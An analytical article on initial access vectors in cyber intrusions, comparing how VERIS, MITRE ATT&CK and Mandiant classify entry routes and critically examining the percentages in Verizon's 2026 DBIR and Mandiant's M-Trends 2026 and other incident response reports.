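# How attackers first get into organisations, and whether tests of AI attackers use the same routes

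## What counts as an initial access vector

An initial access vector is the first known means by which an attacker got into a victim's computer systems. For example, an attacker may log in with an employee's password, run code through a flaw in a web server, or persuade a help desk to reset an account. Incident response firms, insurers, police forces and regulators keep records of how intrusions began, and several publish yearly percentages. Organisations use these figures to decide where to spend their security budgets. The figures also matter to researchers who measure how well AI systems can break into networks, because a test that uses a vector real attackers seldom use is weak evidence about real attacks.

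Published percentages for the same year can differ a good deal, partly because they cover different victims and attackers and partly because definitions differ.

### From entry to damage

An intrusion begins with entry, which gives the attacker a foothold, the first account or machine they control inside the victim's environment. The foothold is often worth little in itself, since it may be an ordinary employee's account or a web server with nothing valuable on it. The attacker therefore looks for stronger rights (privilege escalation) and ways to reach other systems (lateral movement). These often happen together, as when an intruder finds an administrator's password on one machine and uses it to log in to twenty more. The damage usually comes last, when the attacker copies data out, encrypts it with ransomware (malware that makes files unreadable until the victim pays), or does both. Dwell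 time is the number of days between entry and detection.

Researchers rehearse attacks of this kind on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack or defence exercises. Some exercises have an assumed-breach start, in which the organisers give the attacker a foothold in the network.

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the US telecommunications company Verizon, distinguishes incidents from breaches. An incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone with no right to see it. A successful attack that floods a website with traffic until it goes down is normally an incident but not a breach.

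### The main ways in

An exploit uses a software flaw to gain access. The flaw is a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch exists, and an n-day once it is public. Many exploits target edge devices, which are the VPN gateways, firewalls and routers between an organisation's network and the internet. A VPN, or virtual private network, lets staff connect to the internal network from outside. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited in practice.

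In credential abuse, the attacker logs in with someone else's valid password, key or token, so they don't need to exploit a software flaw. These credentials often come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session cookies from an infected device. Session cookies are small files that keep a browser logged in. Multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, makes a stolen password much less useful.

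Phishing uses a deceptive message to get the victim to open an attachment or type a password into a fake page, without live conversation. Pretexting is live deception built on an invented situation, and voice phishing is pretexting by phone. Verizon separates the two because they call for different defences. Training staff to spot a suspicious email does not prepare a help-desk worker for a plausible caller who says he has lost his phone and needs his account reset.

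Prior compromise is entry through a foothold that a different attacker has already established. Criminals called initial access brokers make a business of selling such footholds. Another vector is misconfiguration, where a system's settings leave it open even though its software has no flaw, as with a database that anyone on the internet can read. Some attackers also get in through a supplier or with an employee's help.

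### Two vocabularies for recording an intrusion

Verizon's report relies on VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Analysts use it to describe four aspects of an incident: the actor (who was behind it), the action (what they did), the asset (what they affected) and the attribute (whether confidentiality, integrity or availability suffered). The seven categories of action are malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Each has narrower varieties, such as "use of stolen credentials" under hacking.

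One record can hold several actions, so the percentages need not add up to 100. Verizon gives the example of five breaches in which attackers phished someone, installed a program that logs keystrokes and then used stolen credentials. Social, malware and hacking actions each appear in 100% of these breaches, so the total is 300%. A record that lists phishing, stolen credentials and ransomware does not by itself establish which came first, so somebody has to work that out from the case. Verizon's notes on the VERIS schema mention the sequence of events only as a candidate feature for version 2.0.

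ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is instead organised into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, and a technique is a way of reaching it. There are 15 tactics. Reconnaissance and Resource Development cover preparation, Initial Access covers entry, and later tactics include Persistence (keeping the foothold), Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration and Impact. Initial Access has 11 techniques, ranging from phishing and exploiting public-facing applications to using infected USB sticks and nearby Wi-Fi networks.

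A technique can serve more than one tactic. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017) places the use of someone else's account under persistence, privilege escalation and evasion as well as initial access. So when a report tags an intrusion with "Valid Accounts", the attacker may have got in with a password or only used one later.

Translating between VERIS and ATT&CK takes judgement. In the *VERIS methodology* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre connected with MITRE, one VERIS value can correspond to several ATT&CK techniques, and one technique to several VERIS values. The methodology leaves out VERIS's error and environmental categories because ATT&CK describes only what adversaries do on purpose. For example, an employee's email that sends a customer list to the wrong address is a breach in VERIS but isn't covered by ATT&CK.

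Sources define even familiar terms differently. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *action.hacking.variety.Exploit vuln* defines a VERIS exploit as involving a vulnerability in code, not a misconfiguration. The center's *VERIS action.hacking.variety.Use of stolen creds Mappings* includes factory-default passwords under stolen credentials, along with credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from one site on many others. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, uses its own categories.

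| | VERIS | MITRE ATT&CK | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | A vulnerability in code; misconfiguration excluded | A bug, a temporary glitch or a misconfiguration in an internet-facing system | A software vulnerability with a CVE identifier, its number in the public register of flaws |
| Use of someone else's login | Stolen or default credentials, including credential stuffing | Valid Accounts, including default accounts; a VPN login also fits External Remote Services | Credentials from infostealers, exposed databases, code repositories or criminal forums |
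| Deception by phone | Pretexting, separate from phishing | A sub-technique of phishing | Voice phishing, separate from email phishing |

An analyst who follows ATT&CK can therefore count an attack through a carelessly exposed server as exploitation, while one who follows VERIS would not. "Phishing" in an ATT&CK-based report may also include phone calls that Verizon and Mandiant would put in a different category.

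### Three choices behind a percentage

A percentage can count breaches in which a method was the attacker's first known action, or breaches in which it was used at any point. Verizon found that credential abuse was the first action in 13% of breaches and occurred at some point in 39%. An intruder who enters through a firewall flaw and then uses an administrator's password counts only towards the 39%. The percentages also depend on which first actions are tracked. Verizon added pretexting to its tracked vectors in 2026, which moved some breaches out of the credential abuse category. Without that change, the 13% would have been 16%.

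The "first known" vector may also not be the first, because investigators work backwards from the damage until the evidence runs out. Mandiant says its stolen-credentials category typically includes cases where the earliest evidence of malicious activity is a login with valid credentials. Investigators may be unable to find out how the attacker got the password. If the attacker phished it a year earlier and the email is gone, the case will probably look like credential abuse.

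Analysts also have to separate the entry route from the weakness that enabled it. When an attacker uses a stolen password to log in to a VPN that lacks MFA, the login is the route and the missing MFA is the weakness. MITRE ATT&CK describes the login as a technique and MFA as a mitigation. Other sources mix the two. Verizon, for example, traces many recent breaches through cloud suppliers to root causes such as missing MFA and poor credential rotation. Such a list of root causes may cover the same breaches as a figure for credential abuse, so it would be a mistake to add the two.

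Supplier involvement also overlaps with the routes. Verizon counts a breach as third-party if it depended on a vulnerability in a vendor's product, a definition that covers most exploits. Mandiant reserves "third-party compromise" for an attacker who gets into one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and uses that access to reach others. Verizon would therefore count a breach through a commercial vendor's unpatched firewall as third-party, while Mandiant would classify it only as an exploit.

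Many investigations never establish how the attacker got in. Mandiant calculates each vector's share only from investigations in which it could identify an initial vector, and Verizon treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves it out of its sample sizes. Verizon's figures for entry routes also exclude breaches caused by error or by insiders misusing their access.

Suppose a firm handles 200 cases, identifies the route in 120, and finds an exploit in 36 of those. Exploits make up 30% of the identified cases, but their share of all 200 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 80 unexplained cases began with an exploit, to 58%, if all of them did. In general, if a firm identifies the route in a fraction *k* of its cases and a given route has the share *s* among those, the route's share of all cases lies between *sk* and *sk* + (1 − *k*). The published figure, *s*, describes the whole caseload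 only if the unexplained cases resemble the explained ones, and they may not. MITRE ATT&CK notes that attackers who log in with real credentials may avoid malware to be harder to detect, and an entry that is hard to detect is probably also hard to reconstruct. If so, credential abuse may be more common among the unexplained cases than the explained ones.

### One breach, filed four ways

In an invented example, a bookkeeper at a wholesale company checks her work email on a home computer. An infostealer installed by a pirated game copies her company VPN password from that computer. A broker sells the password. The buyer logs in to the VPN, which has no MFA, gains administrator rights over the following week, and encrypts the company's servers with ransomware.

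A pooled dataset that uses Verizon's model would record this case as an external actor whose actions included the use of stolen credentials and ransomware. Credential abuse is the natural entry for the initial access vector, but an investigator who traced the password back to the home computer could argue that the infostealer was the earliest known action. If the buyer only encrypted files and nobody can confirm that he saw or copied any, the case counts as an incident rather than a breach, and is excluded from every percentage calculated from breaches alone.

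An incident response firm using Mandiant's categories would classify the case as stolen credentials, because Mandiant lists infostealers as one source of them. The classification would be the same whether or not any data left the organisation.

An insurer needs to settle the claim and set next year's premium. Its claims handler might well record a ransomware loss and a VPN without MFA, on a form with no field for how the attacker obtained the password. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, observes that insurers' questionnaires often reflect the risk factors they see in their claims data. That would give insurers more reason to record the missing control than the attacker's route in.

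A data protection regulator would want to know whether the company had exposed personal data and whether its security was adequate. It might record the incident as "ransomware" or "unauthorised access" and list the lack of MFA as the failing. Some public bodies set a lower threshold for an incident. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) defines a confirmed incident as any in which confidentiality, integrity or availability suffered, so encryption alone would qualify.

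These files are sometimes combined. Verizon lists insurers and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office among its contributors, and it converts some partners' records into VERIS. If the insurer passed on only "ransomware, VPN without MFA", the pooled record would contain the weakness and the damage but might have no known first action, in which case the breach would be missing from the figures for entry routes.

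If the broker had instead sent the bookkeeper an infected attachment, planted a backdoor on her office computer and sold access through it, the response firm would label the case prior compromise, even with the same buyer and ransomware, because a separate attacker established the foothold. That label omits the initial phishing email, although an analyst using VERIS could still record it as the first action if investigators found it. The ATT&CK category changes too, because MITRE ATT&CK (2020) puts buying credentials under Reconnaissance, whereas MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Development* includes buying an existing foothold. The boundary between the two is thin, though, because MITRE ATT&CK's *Acquire Access* (2023) extends to access already established through remote services. A broker who used the same stolen password to log in to the VPN himself, then sold the working connection, would also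 have sold a foothold.

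## Pooled breach records in Verizon's annual report

Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) pools records from almost a hundred organisations. The 2026 edition, its nineteenth, covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 breaches. It found that more breaches began with an exploit than with stolen credentials. The trade press led with that result, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that it was the first time in the report's history that credential theft was not the most common way in. Verizon also changed its categories and sources that year, which makes it harder to tell how much attackers changed their habits.

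### Who sends in the records

The contributors include large incident response companies, small forensics firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. CISA, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the UK's National Crime Agency and the cyber insurer Coalition all contribute. Verizon adds its own investigations, along with incidents that victims or others have made public.

Verizon's investigators enter their cases directly in VERIS. Some partners do the same, and Verizon converts the other partners' records from their own formats. Contributors leave out anything that would identify the victim. Software then adds missing values and checks each record against the VERIS rules. It repeats this process nightly for about two months, while staff clean the data and discuss problems with the partners. Because the records are anonymous, it must be hard to tell when an insurer and a response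 firm have both reported the same breach, and the methodology appendix does not describe a way of removing such duplicates.

A record needs at least one known category of action, such as hacking or malware, to enter the pool. Normally it also needs at least seven details across 34 fields, but Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed breaches, so a breach can count even when very little is known about it. For instance, in the table that sorts 22,625 breaches by industry and organisation size, 15,006 have no size recorded.

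With so many breaches, the confidence intervals are narrow. Verizon gives a maximum margin of 0.9 percentage points for breaches at the 95% level. For the headline exploit share, 31% of a sample of 20,023, the textbook formula gives about 0.6 points either way.

That formula assumes that the breaches are independent, and many are not. In the late summer of 2025, a ransomware gang used a single zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, to compromise more than 100 organisations, so all of those breaches reflect one choice of entry route. If, for illustration, all breaches came in batches of twenty with a shared route, the effective sample would shrink to about 1,000 and the margin would grow to nearly 3 points.

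The intervals also do not account for bias in which breaches reach Verizon. In its methodology appendix, Verizon calls its data a sample of convenience and its work exploratory, and does not claim that the findings represent all breaches. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the pool than classified ones, and a type that is very common in a given year, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented because so many samples are available.

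Tony Martin-Vegue adds in his appendix that the pool includes an attack only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and a contributor could obtain a record of it. So the 31% figure for exploits doesn't measure a company's chance of suffering one or the share of attackers who try one. If attackers try route *i* *aᵢ* times and succeed with probability *pᵢ*, the route's share of breaches is *aᵢpᵢ* divided by the sum of *aⱼpⱼ* over all routes *j*.

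One route's share can therefore grow because defenders have blocked another. In a hypothetical set of 100 breaches, 20 begin with exploits, 22 with stolen credentials and 58 in other ways. If wider use of MFA halves the credential breaches to 11, 89 breaches remain and the exploit share rises from 20% to 22%, although the number of exploit breaches is still 20.

### First actions in the 2026 edition

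Verizon publishes shares for four initial access vectors: exploits at 31%, phishing at 16%, credential abuse at 13% and pretexting at 6%. The sample is 20,023 breaches, or 19,905 in the version of the chart that shows the trend over time.

Verizon's (2026) press release describes the 31% as a share of "all breaches", but the chart leaves out error and insider misuse. About 6,200 breaches in the sample began with an exploit, or roughly 27% of the full 22,625.

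The four shares add up to only 66%, and Verizon does not give percentages for the other categories. Some of the remaining third of breaches will have begun in other known ways, such as a guessed password or a fake software download. But for many of them, probably nobody could tell Verizon how the attacker got in.

The sample sizes suggest this. Subtracting the 1,750 error breaches and 766 misuse breaches from the total leaves about 20,100, almost exactly the chart's sample size, so Verizon can't have excluded many breaches for lacking a known first action. Yet the second most common action in its breach data, after ransomware, is "Other", which Verizon says covers hacking and malware that it knows occurred but could not classify. A breach recorded only as "ransomware" or "other hacking" would presumably count towards the sample but not towards any of the four routes.

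This makes the DBIR hard to compare with reports like Mandiant's, which calculates shares only from cases with an identified vector. If every breach in the missing third were of unknown origin, the comparable DBIR figures would be 47% for exploits, 24% for phishing, 20% for credential abuse and 9% for pretexting. The true figures on that basis are lower, because some of those breaches had a known route, but comparing Verizon's 31% directly with a response firm's percentage probably still understates exploits in the DBIR.

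One route can also lead to another. A caller who talks an employee into revealing a password has used pretexting, and logging in with that password is credential abuse. Phishing often leads to credential abuse in the same way. If Verizon counts any breaches under two routes, the four categories together cover less than 66% of the sample.

Verizon also breaks the shares down by industry, organisation size and region. Small businesses here are those with up to 1,000 employees. The last column gives the share of breaches that involved a third party.

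| | Exploit | Phishing | Credential abuse | Third party involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 16% | 13% | 48% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% | 40% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% | 34% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% | 32% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% | 61% |
| Public administration | 40% | 20% | 8% | 36% |
| Retail | 42% | 9% | 14% | 68% |
| Small businesses | 26% | 9% | 13% | 55% |
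| Asia and the Pacific | 42% | 15% | 25% | 69% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 47% | 28% | 6% | 54% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 44% | 20% | 5% | 74% |
| Northern America | 30% | 12% | 20% | 43% |

Exploits rank first in every row, although in finance their small lead over phishing could be due to chance. Credential abuse varies much more, from 5% in Latin America and the Caribbean to 25% in Asia and the Pacific. Attackers may well behave differently in different regions, but the organisations that contribute data also differ. Verizon attributes some of the unusual pattern in Asia and the Pacific to which organisations there send it data and what kinds of case they see.

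The regional figures for exploits don't fit the overall share of 31% very well. Three are above 40% and the fourth is 30%, so their average, weighted by the number of breaches, is about 38%. The most likely explanation is that some 4,600 breaches have no region attached, and that records with so little detail seldom list an exploit either. Verizon may instead have used narrower samples for the regional figures, since it doesn't print their sizes. Either way, the overall share depends a good deal on how many poorly documented breaches are in the pool.

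### Did exploits overtake stolen credentials?

In the previous edition, exploits accounted for 20% of first actions and credential abuse for 22%. According to Passwork, which sells password-management software, Verizon's trend chart shows the share for exploits rising from 6% in 2022 to 31% in 2026.

The claim of a first "in 19 years" appears in both the press release and the news coverage, but the data series behind the comparison seems to be much shorter. The DBIR has had 19 editions, and Verizon writes in the report that it has been tracking initial access vectors for "a few years now".

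Credential abuse's share fell by 9 points, 3 of them because of the new pretexting category. Without that category, credential abuse would have been at 16%. Pretexting accounts for 6%, so its other 3 points must have come from phishing or from routes outside the chart. The ranking would be the same without the new category, since 16% is still about half the exploit figure.

The change in sources is a more serious problem. Verizon says it gained contributors and "doubled down" on collecting data in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. The number of breaches nearly doubled, from the 12,195 that SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) gives for the previous edition. Bulk collection picks up events such as a campaign that compromises a hundred organisations through one flaw, so the exploit share could have risen even if the older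 contributors saw no change.

How exploit-heavy would the additional records need to be? The following calculation is only an illustration, because it relies on an estimated sample size for the previous edition. Errors made up 12% of that edition's breaches and misuse 7%. Taking these away from 12,195 leaves roughly 9,900 breaches for the first-access chart. Assume that the older sources supplied 9,900 breaches again, with exploits still at 20%, and that all the others are new. The exploit share *x* among the new records must then satisfy

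0.20 × 9,900 + *x* × 10,123 = 0.31 × 20,023

which gives *x* ≈ 42%. If the older sources supplied only 8,000 breaches this time, the new ones would need a share of 38%.

The same assumptions can also explain the drop in stolen credentials, whose share fell from 22% to 16% on the old definition. The new records would produce that fall by themselves if 10% of them began with credential abuse. A batch of breaches with 42% exploits and 10% credential abuse is plausible. Manufacturing is fairly close to that mix, with 38% exploits and 11% credential abuse, as is retail, with 42% and 14%. The new records could therefore explain the whole change between the two editions, even if no older contributor saw attackers behave differently.

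Changes in where the recorded breaches took place could have had the same effect. Verizon has spent the last two to three years trying to make its data less weighted towards North America, where exploits start a smaller share of breaches than in any of the other three regions. The European breaches it adds are more likely than North American ones to have started with an exploit, and much less likely to have started with a stolen password.

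Data from ransomware groups is unreliable for a different reason. The groups repost old breaches, claim other gangs' victims and sometimes make victims up. When Verizon compared the groups' published victims with payments into their cryptocurrency wallets, the median group had been paid by only about 9% of the victims it named, whereas 31% of organisations paid in Verizon's separate data on ransomware cases. Some of the gap arises because victims who pay quickly may never appear on a gang's website, but Verizon suspects that a significant share of the published entries could be fabricated. Any fabricated entries in the pooled data would probably have no known entry route, so they would lower the shares of all four vectors rather than favour exploits.

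There are still good reasons to believe the rise is real. The exploit share had more than tripled between 2022 and the 2025 edition, before the latest expansion. Bulk collection may have contributed to that earlier growth too, since "doubled down" implies that Verizon was already doing some, but it would have to explain a very large increase. Exploits also lead in every industry and region in the table, including healthcare and finance, where the mix of contributors is presumably different. Organisations also took longer to patch flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025 than the year before, which would have given attackers more chances.

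Attackers did exploit zero-days in Microsoft's SharePoint, Citrix's NetScaler, SAP's NetWeaver and Oracle's software during 2025, so leaving such campaigns out would make the DBIR a worse description of that year. But comparing years is difficult, because Verizon may have missed more of the equivalent breaches in earlier editions. The evidence supports the conclusion that exploits were by a wide margin the most common known first action in the 2026 pool. There is much weaker evidence that they actually became 50% more common within a year.

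Credential abuse still leads when the count includes every stage of a breach, appearing in 39% of breaches compared with 32% for exploits (the samples differ slightly). About 6,200 breaches began with an exploit and about 6,300 involved one at any stage, so a recorded exploit is nearly always the way in. Stolen credentials were the first known action in about 2,600 breaches but appeared in nearly 7,800, so in roughly two thirds of the breaches with credential abuse, the attacker had already got in another way, or at least the record lists something else first.

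Organisations would be mistaken to move money from passwords to patching because of the gap between 31% and 13%. Verizon calls credential abuse a chokepoint because so many different attacks pass through it. The outside experts quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also warned against treating it as a secondary concern.

In its press release, Verizon describes the rise from 20% to 31% as happening "in an AI world", but acknowledges that the data predate the latest frontier models. The first-access chart does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not, so the rise does not measure AI's effect on exploitation in 2025.

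### Third parties and edge devices

Verizon found a third party involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier and about 15% the year before that. Its definition of third-party involvement covers far more than attackers getting in through a supplier's network.

Verizon groups together three kinds of vendor relationship. In the first, the vendor makes software that the victim runs on its own systems, and the attacker uses a flaw or a planted back door in that software. In the second, the vendor stores the victim's data, and the attacker breaks into the vendor or logs in to the victim's account there. In the third, the vendor has a connection to the victim's internal systems or credentials for them. Attackers reached the retailer Target this way more than a decade ago.

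A breach can fit more than one of these. In a 2025 campaign, attackers obtained authentication tokens from Drift, a Salesloft application that connects to the customer-management platform Salesforce, and used them to copy customers' data from Salesforce. Each breach involved both a vendor with access to the victim's data and another vendor that stored it.

Most exploits fall under the software part of the third-party definition, so the 48% and the 31% largely overlap, and a rise in exploits automatically raises the third-party figure.

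The size of that effect can be estimated using the same approximate sample for the 2025 edition as before. Breaches that began with an exploit rose from about 16% of all breaches to about 27%. If all of them counted as third-party, they would account for 11 of the 18 points by which the third-party share grew. Breaches through suppliers in the narrower sense, without an exploit as the first action, would have risen from about 14% to 21%, which is still substantial but smaller than the rise from 30% to 48%. Both narrower figures would be somewhat higher if exploits of software that the victim wrote itself were not counted as third-party.

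Public administration looks like an exception, with exploits at 40% and third-party involvement at only 36%, because the two figures have different denominators. Verizon removes errors and misuse before it calculates the exploit share but leaves them in for the third-party share. This affects the comparison because insiders are behind 44% of the sector's breaches, mostly through mistakes such as letters sent to the wrong address.

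Comparing editions also exaggerates the rise in breaches involving network devices. The asset category "Network", which includes routers and firewalls, appeared in 0.3% of breaches in the 2025 edition and in 5% of those where the affected asset is known in the 2026 edition, about a seventeenfold increase. But Verizon has changed how it records cases involving remote access. It now puts the device under "Network" instead of "Server", because the device sits at the edge of the organisation's network. Under the new coding, the 2025 edition's figure is 1.5%, so the share rose a little over threefold. That increase is still large enough to matter, since attackers have favoured edge devices.

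Even so, the 5% of breaches in the Network category come to only about 1,000, while some 6,200 breaches began with an exploit. On this coding, at least five out of six exploits hit something other than a network device, presumably most often a server running a web application. But the coding may be incomplete. Elsewhere in the report, Verizon attributes 29% of small-business breaches to unpatched flaws in edge devices. That would be about 1,800 breaches, more than the Network category contains for organisations of all sizes.

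### Where misconfiguration is counted

Misconfiguration is hard to find among the DBIR's entry routes because VERIS normally classes it as a kind of error, alongside sending data to the wrong recipient and losing a laptop. Verizon describes the typical case as someone putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. Misconfigurations made up 13% of error breaches, or around 230 cases, which is about 1% of all breaches in the pool.

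The first-access chart leaves out error breaches, and VERIS doesn't count an attack on a badly configured system as an exploit. An attacker who copies an open database needs neither an exploit nor a password. If the victim reports only the mistake, the chart will omit the case. Misconfiguration would therefore look like a rare way in, however often attackers used it.

Security researchers discover most of these exposed data stores, and usually try to warn the owner. Verizon says it doesn't know how often someone with worse intentions had already found and copied the data. The number of reported errors also depends on the law. Government bodies, for example, must often report more kinds of incident than private companies, which Verizon gives as one reason why errors are so prominent in the figures for government.

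Other data in the report show that insecure settings are common, though they don't measure how many breaches result. A research partner gave Verizon records from inside the cloud environments of third-party suppliers, including 7,513 observations of missing or badly secured MFA. Half of these problems were gone within about a month, but roughly 32% remained at the end of the tracking period. Only 23% of the organisations fixed all of theirs. This is consistent with most of the problems being fixed, because a company that repairs nine accounts out of ten still has one without proper MFA.

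Weak passwords and excessive permissions lasted much longer. It took almost eight months for half of those problems to disappear, and 31% of organisations resolved all of them. This sample is far smaller, at 354 observations. Permissions are also harder to fix than MFA, because someone has to decide what each account needs to do.

In a snapshot from a different cloud dataset, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without MFA on a service that rents out computing infrastructure. On Snowflake, a cloud data platform, the figure was 14%. Verizon thinks Snowflake customers had learned from an earlier campaign in which attackers logged in to accounts on the platform with stolen credentials.

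These percentages measure exposure and cannot be converted into a share of breaches, because attackers may never target most of the accounts they count. When an attacker does log in to one of those accounts with a stolen password, the breach normally appears in the chart under credential abuse.

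## Case files of incident response firms and insurers

Incident response firms publish statistics about the intrusions that clients hire them to investigate. A single firm's caseload is far smaller than Verizon's pool, but its investigators examine the evidence themselves and classify every case by the same rules. For 2025, some firms found that exploits were the most common way in, while others found that attackers usually logged in with someone else's credentials.

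### Mandiant's investigations in 2025

*M-Trends 2026* covers investigations from January to December 2025. Among the cases in which Mandiant could identify the entry route, exploits were the most common for the sixth year running. The table compares all of these cases with two subsets, ransomware cases and intrusions into a victim's cloud services. A dash means the route has no separate figure, so any cases are counted under "Other".

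| Route | All cases | Ransomware | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | – | 23% |
| Prior compromise | 10% | 30% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Web compromise | 8% | 10% | – |
| Email phishing | 6% | – | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | – | 14% |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | – | 17% |
| Brute force | – | 20% | – |
| Other | 13% | 3% | 9% |

Web compromise covers malicious adverts, manipulated search results and legitimate websites that attackers have altered to infect visitors. Brute force means trying many passwords until one works. "Other" also includes ClickFix and SQL injection. In ClickFix, a web page tricks visitors into running a harmful command to fix an invented problem. In SQL injection, an attacker sends database commands through a website's input fields. Mandiant's definition of an exploit requires a CVE identifier, which a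 flaw in a website that the victim built itself normally lacks, so the definition can exclude SQL injection that many people would call an exploit.

Mandiant reports more than 500,000 hours of investigation but not the number of cases, which was probably 412. With that total, more than forty of the report's percentages, covering victims' industries, dwell times and attackers' techniques, correspond to whole numbers of cases. For example, financial firms made up 14.6% of victims, which would be 60 cases. A larger total could also produce these percentages, but 412 is very unlikely to fit all of them to one decimal place by coincidence. The same method gives 54 ransomware cases, and only 30 in which Mandiant identified the entry route.

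In a caseload this size, one percentage point is at most about four cases, so voice phishing, prior compromise and stolen credentials are only a few cases apart and their order means little. The lead of exploits over every other route is much more reliable.

Email phishing changed most over several years, falling from 22% in 2022 to 17%, 14% and then 6% in 2025. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% in one year. Prior compromise rose from 8% to 10% and insiders from 5% to 6%. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false or stolen identities.

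Voice phishing grew noticeably in 2025, and some of that growth may be connected with the fall in stolen credentials. In one campaign, callers persuaded employees to hand over credentials and authorise a doctored version of a business application. In another, callers posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords and change MFA settings. Attackers in both campaigns obtained working logins, so investigators who found no trace of the phone call would probably have recorded the cases as stolen credentials. Mandiant now also separates live conversation from messages in its categories, which makes such calls more visible in the statistics. Email and voice phishing together account for 17% of identified cases, so deception remained a common way in even as email phishing declined.

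### Ransomware, cloud and regional differences

Prior compromise was the most common starting point for ransomware cases, at 30%, up from 15% in 2024. If the estimate of 30 identified cases is right, that is nine cases, only one more than began with an exploit. The 2024 rate would have given four or five. The standard margin of error for nine cases out of 30 is about 16 percentage points either way, so the increase could well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

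Mandiant found that in these ransomware cases, the group that handed over the foothold had most often got in through a web compromise. If that was true of five of the nine cases, web compromise would have started eight of the 30 intrusions, as many as exploits did. A company that wanted to prevent ransomware would therefore learn more from how the first group got in than from the label "prior compromise".

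Cloud intrusions differ from the full caseload. Voice phishing is the most common way in, and exploits account for only 6%, probably because customers of a cloud service don't run the provider's servers. An attacker who wants one customer's data usually needs a login or an application that the customer has authorised. Third-party compromise is also much more common in cloud intrusions than in the full caseload.

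Exploits started 51% of the identified intrusions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 28% in the Americas, and 33% in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. The dwell-time percentages suggest caseloads of about 67, 292 and 51 respectively. Verizon also finds a larger exploit share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa than in North America, so the difference probably isn't due only to which organisations send records to Verizon. The Asia-Pacific share fell from 64% to 33% in one year, but with so few cases it is hard to tell whether attackers changed their habits or the drop was chance.

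### Edge devices and application servers

Security companies often describe edge devices as the main target of exploits. The previous edition of M-Trends supported this. According to CyberScoop, the flaw that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2024 investigations was in GlobalProtect, the VPN feature of Palo Alto Networks' firewall software. Attackers first used three of the four most exploited flaws as zero-days. GreyNoise (2026), which sells data about internet scanning and attacks, reports that the next three flaws after the GlobalProtect one were in Ivanti Connect Secure, Ivanti Policy Secure and Fortinet's FortiClient EMS.

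GreyNoise loosely describes all four as edge devices. FortiClient EMS is a server for managing security software on employees' computers, not a VPN gateway, firewall or router, but most products on the list control access to a network.

The three most exploited flaws in the 2025 investigations were all in business application servers that were reachable from the internet:

| Product | What organisations use it for | Exploitation |
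|---|---|---|
| SAP NetWeaver | Running business applications | At least four groups used the flaw before the April 2025 patch, and six more did so afterwards |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | Finance and operations | Attackers probably used it as a zero-day in August 2025 |
| Microsoft SharePoint | Storing and sharing documents | At least two groups used it before the July 2025 patches, and three more did so afterwards |

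All three flaws, alone or combined with a second flaw, let attackers run code on the server without logging in. Most of the groups Mandiant observed on SAP and SharePoint servers established a foothold and looked around. One group used the SharePoint flaw to deploy ransomware.

A few campaigns can substantially change such a list. Mandiant found one malware family from the Oracle campaign in 3.2% of its investigations, or about 13 cases, which was more than any other family. Probably no more than about 115 cases began with an exploit, so this campaign may account for around a ninth of them.

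A ranking of individual flaws also can't show which type of product attackers exploit most. Suppose attackers exploit five edge-device flaws in six cases each and three application-server flaws in eight cases each. The application-server flaws would take the top three places with 24 cases in total, although the edge-device flaws would account for 30. Mandiant did investigate many attacks on edge devices in 2025. One espionage group exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months, and a ransomware group got in through known flaws in network edge devices.

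The new list weakens the claim that edge devices dominate but doesn't disprove it. Verizon's data also weaken the claim, since most of the exploits there hit something other than a network device. Edge devices may still dominate at small companies. The security company Sophos reports in *Nowhere, man* (2026) that attackers used one flaw in SonicWall's firewall software in 35 (67%) of the 52 cases where it could confirm which flaw they had used. In the report's caseload, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees.

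Many of those attackers were using old flaws. In the Sophos data, the median time between the vendor's advisory or patch and the attack was 322 days. Mandiant estimates an average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. These results are compatible because Mandiant measures when attackers start using a flaw, while Sophos measures how old the flaw was when an attacker used it against a particular victim. Attackers can use a flaw as a zero-day and still exploit it a year later on a firewall that nobody has updated.

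### How other response firms' figures compare

| Firm | Cases and period | Denominator | Leading categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | About 412 (calculated), January to December 2025 | Cases with an identified route | Exploits 32%, voice phishing 11%, prior compromise 10% |
| Sophos | 661, November 2024 to October 2025 | All cases | Credentials of unknown origin 42%, exploits 16%, brute force 16% |
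| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750, October 2024 to September 2025 | Incidents | Phishing 22%, exploits 22% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents in 2025 | All incidents | Valid account without MFA 44%, exploits 25%, exposed services 7% |

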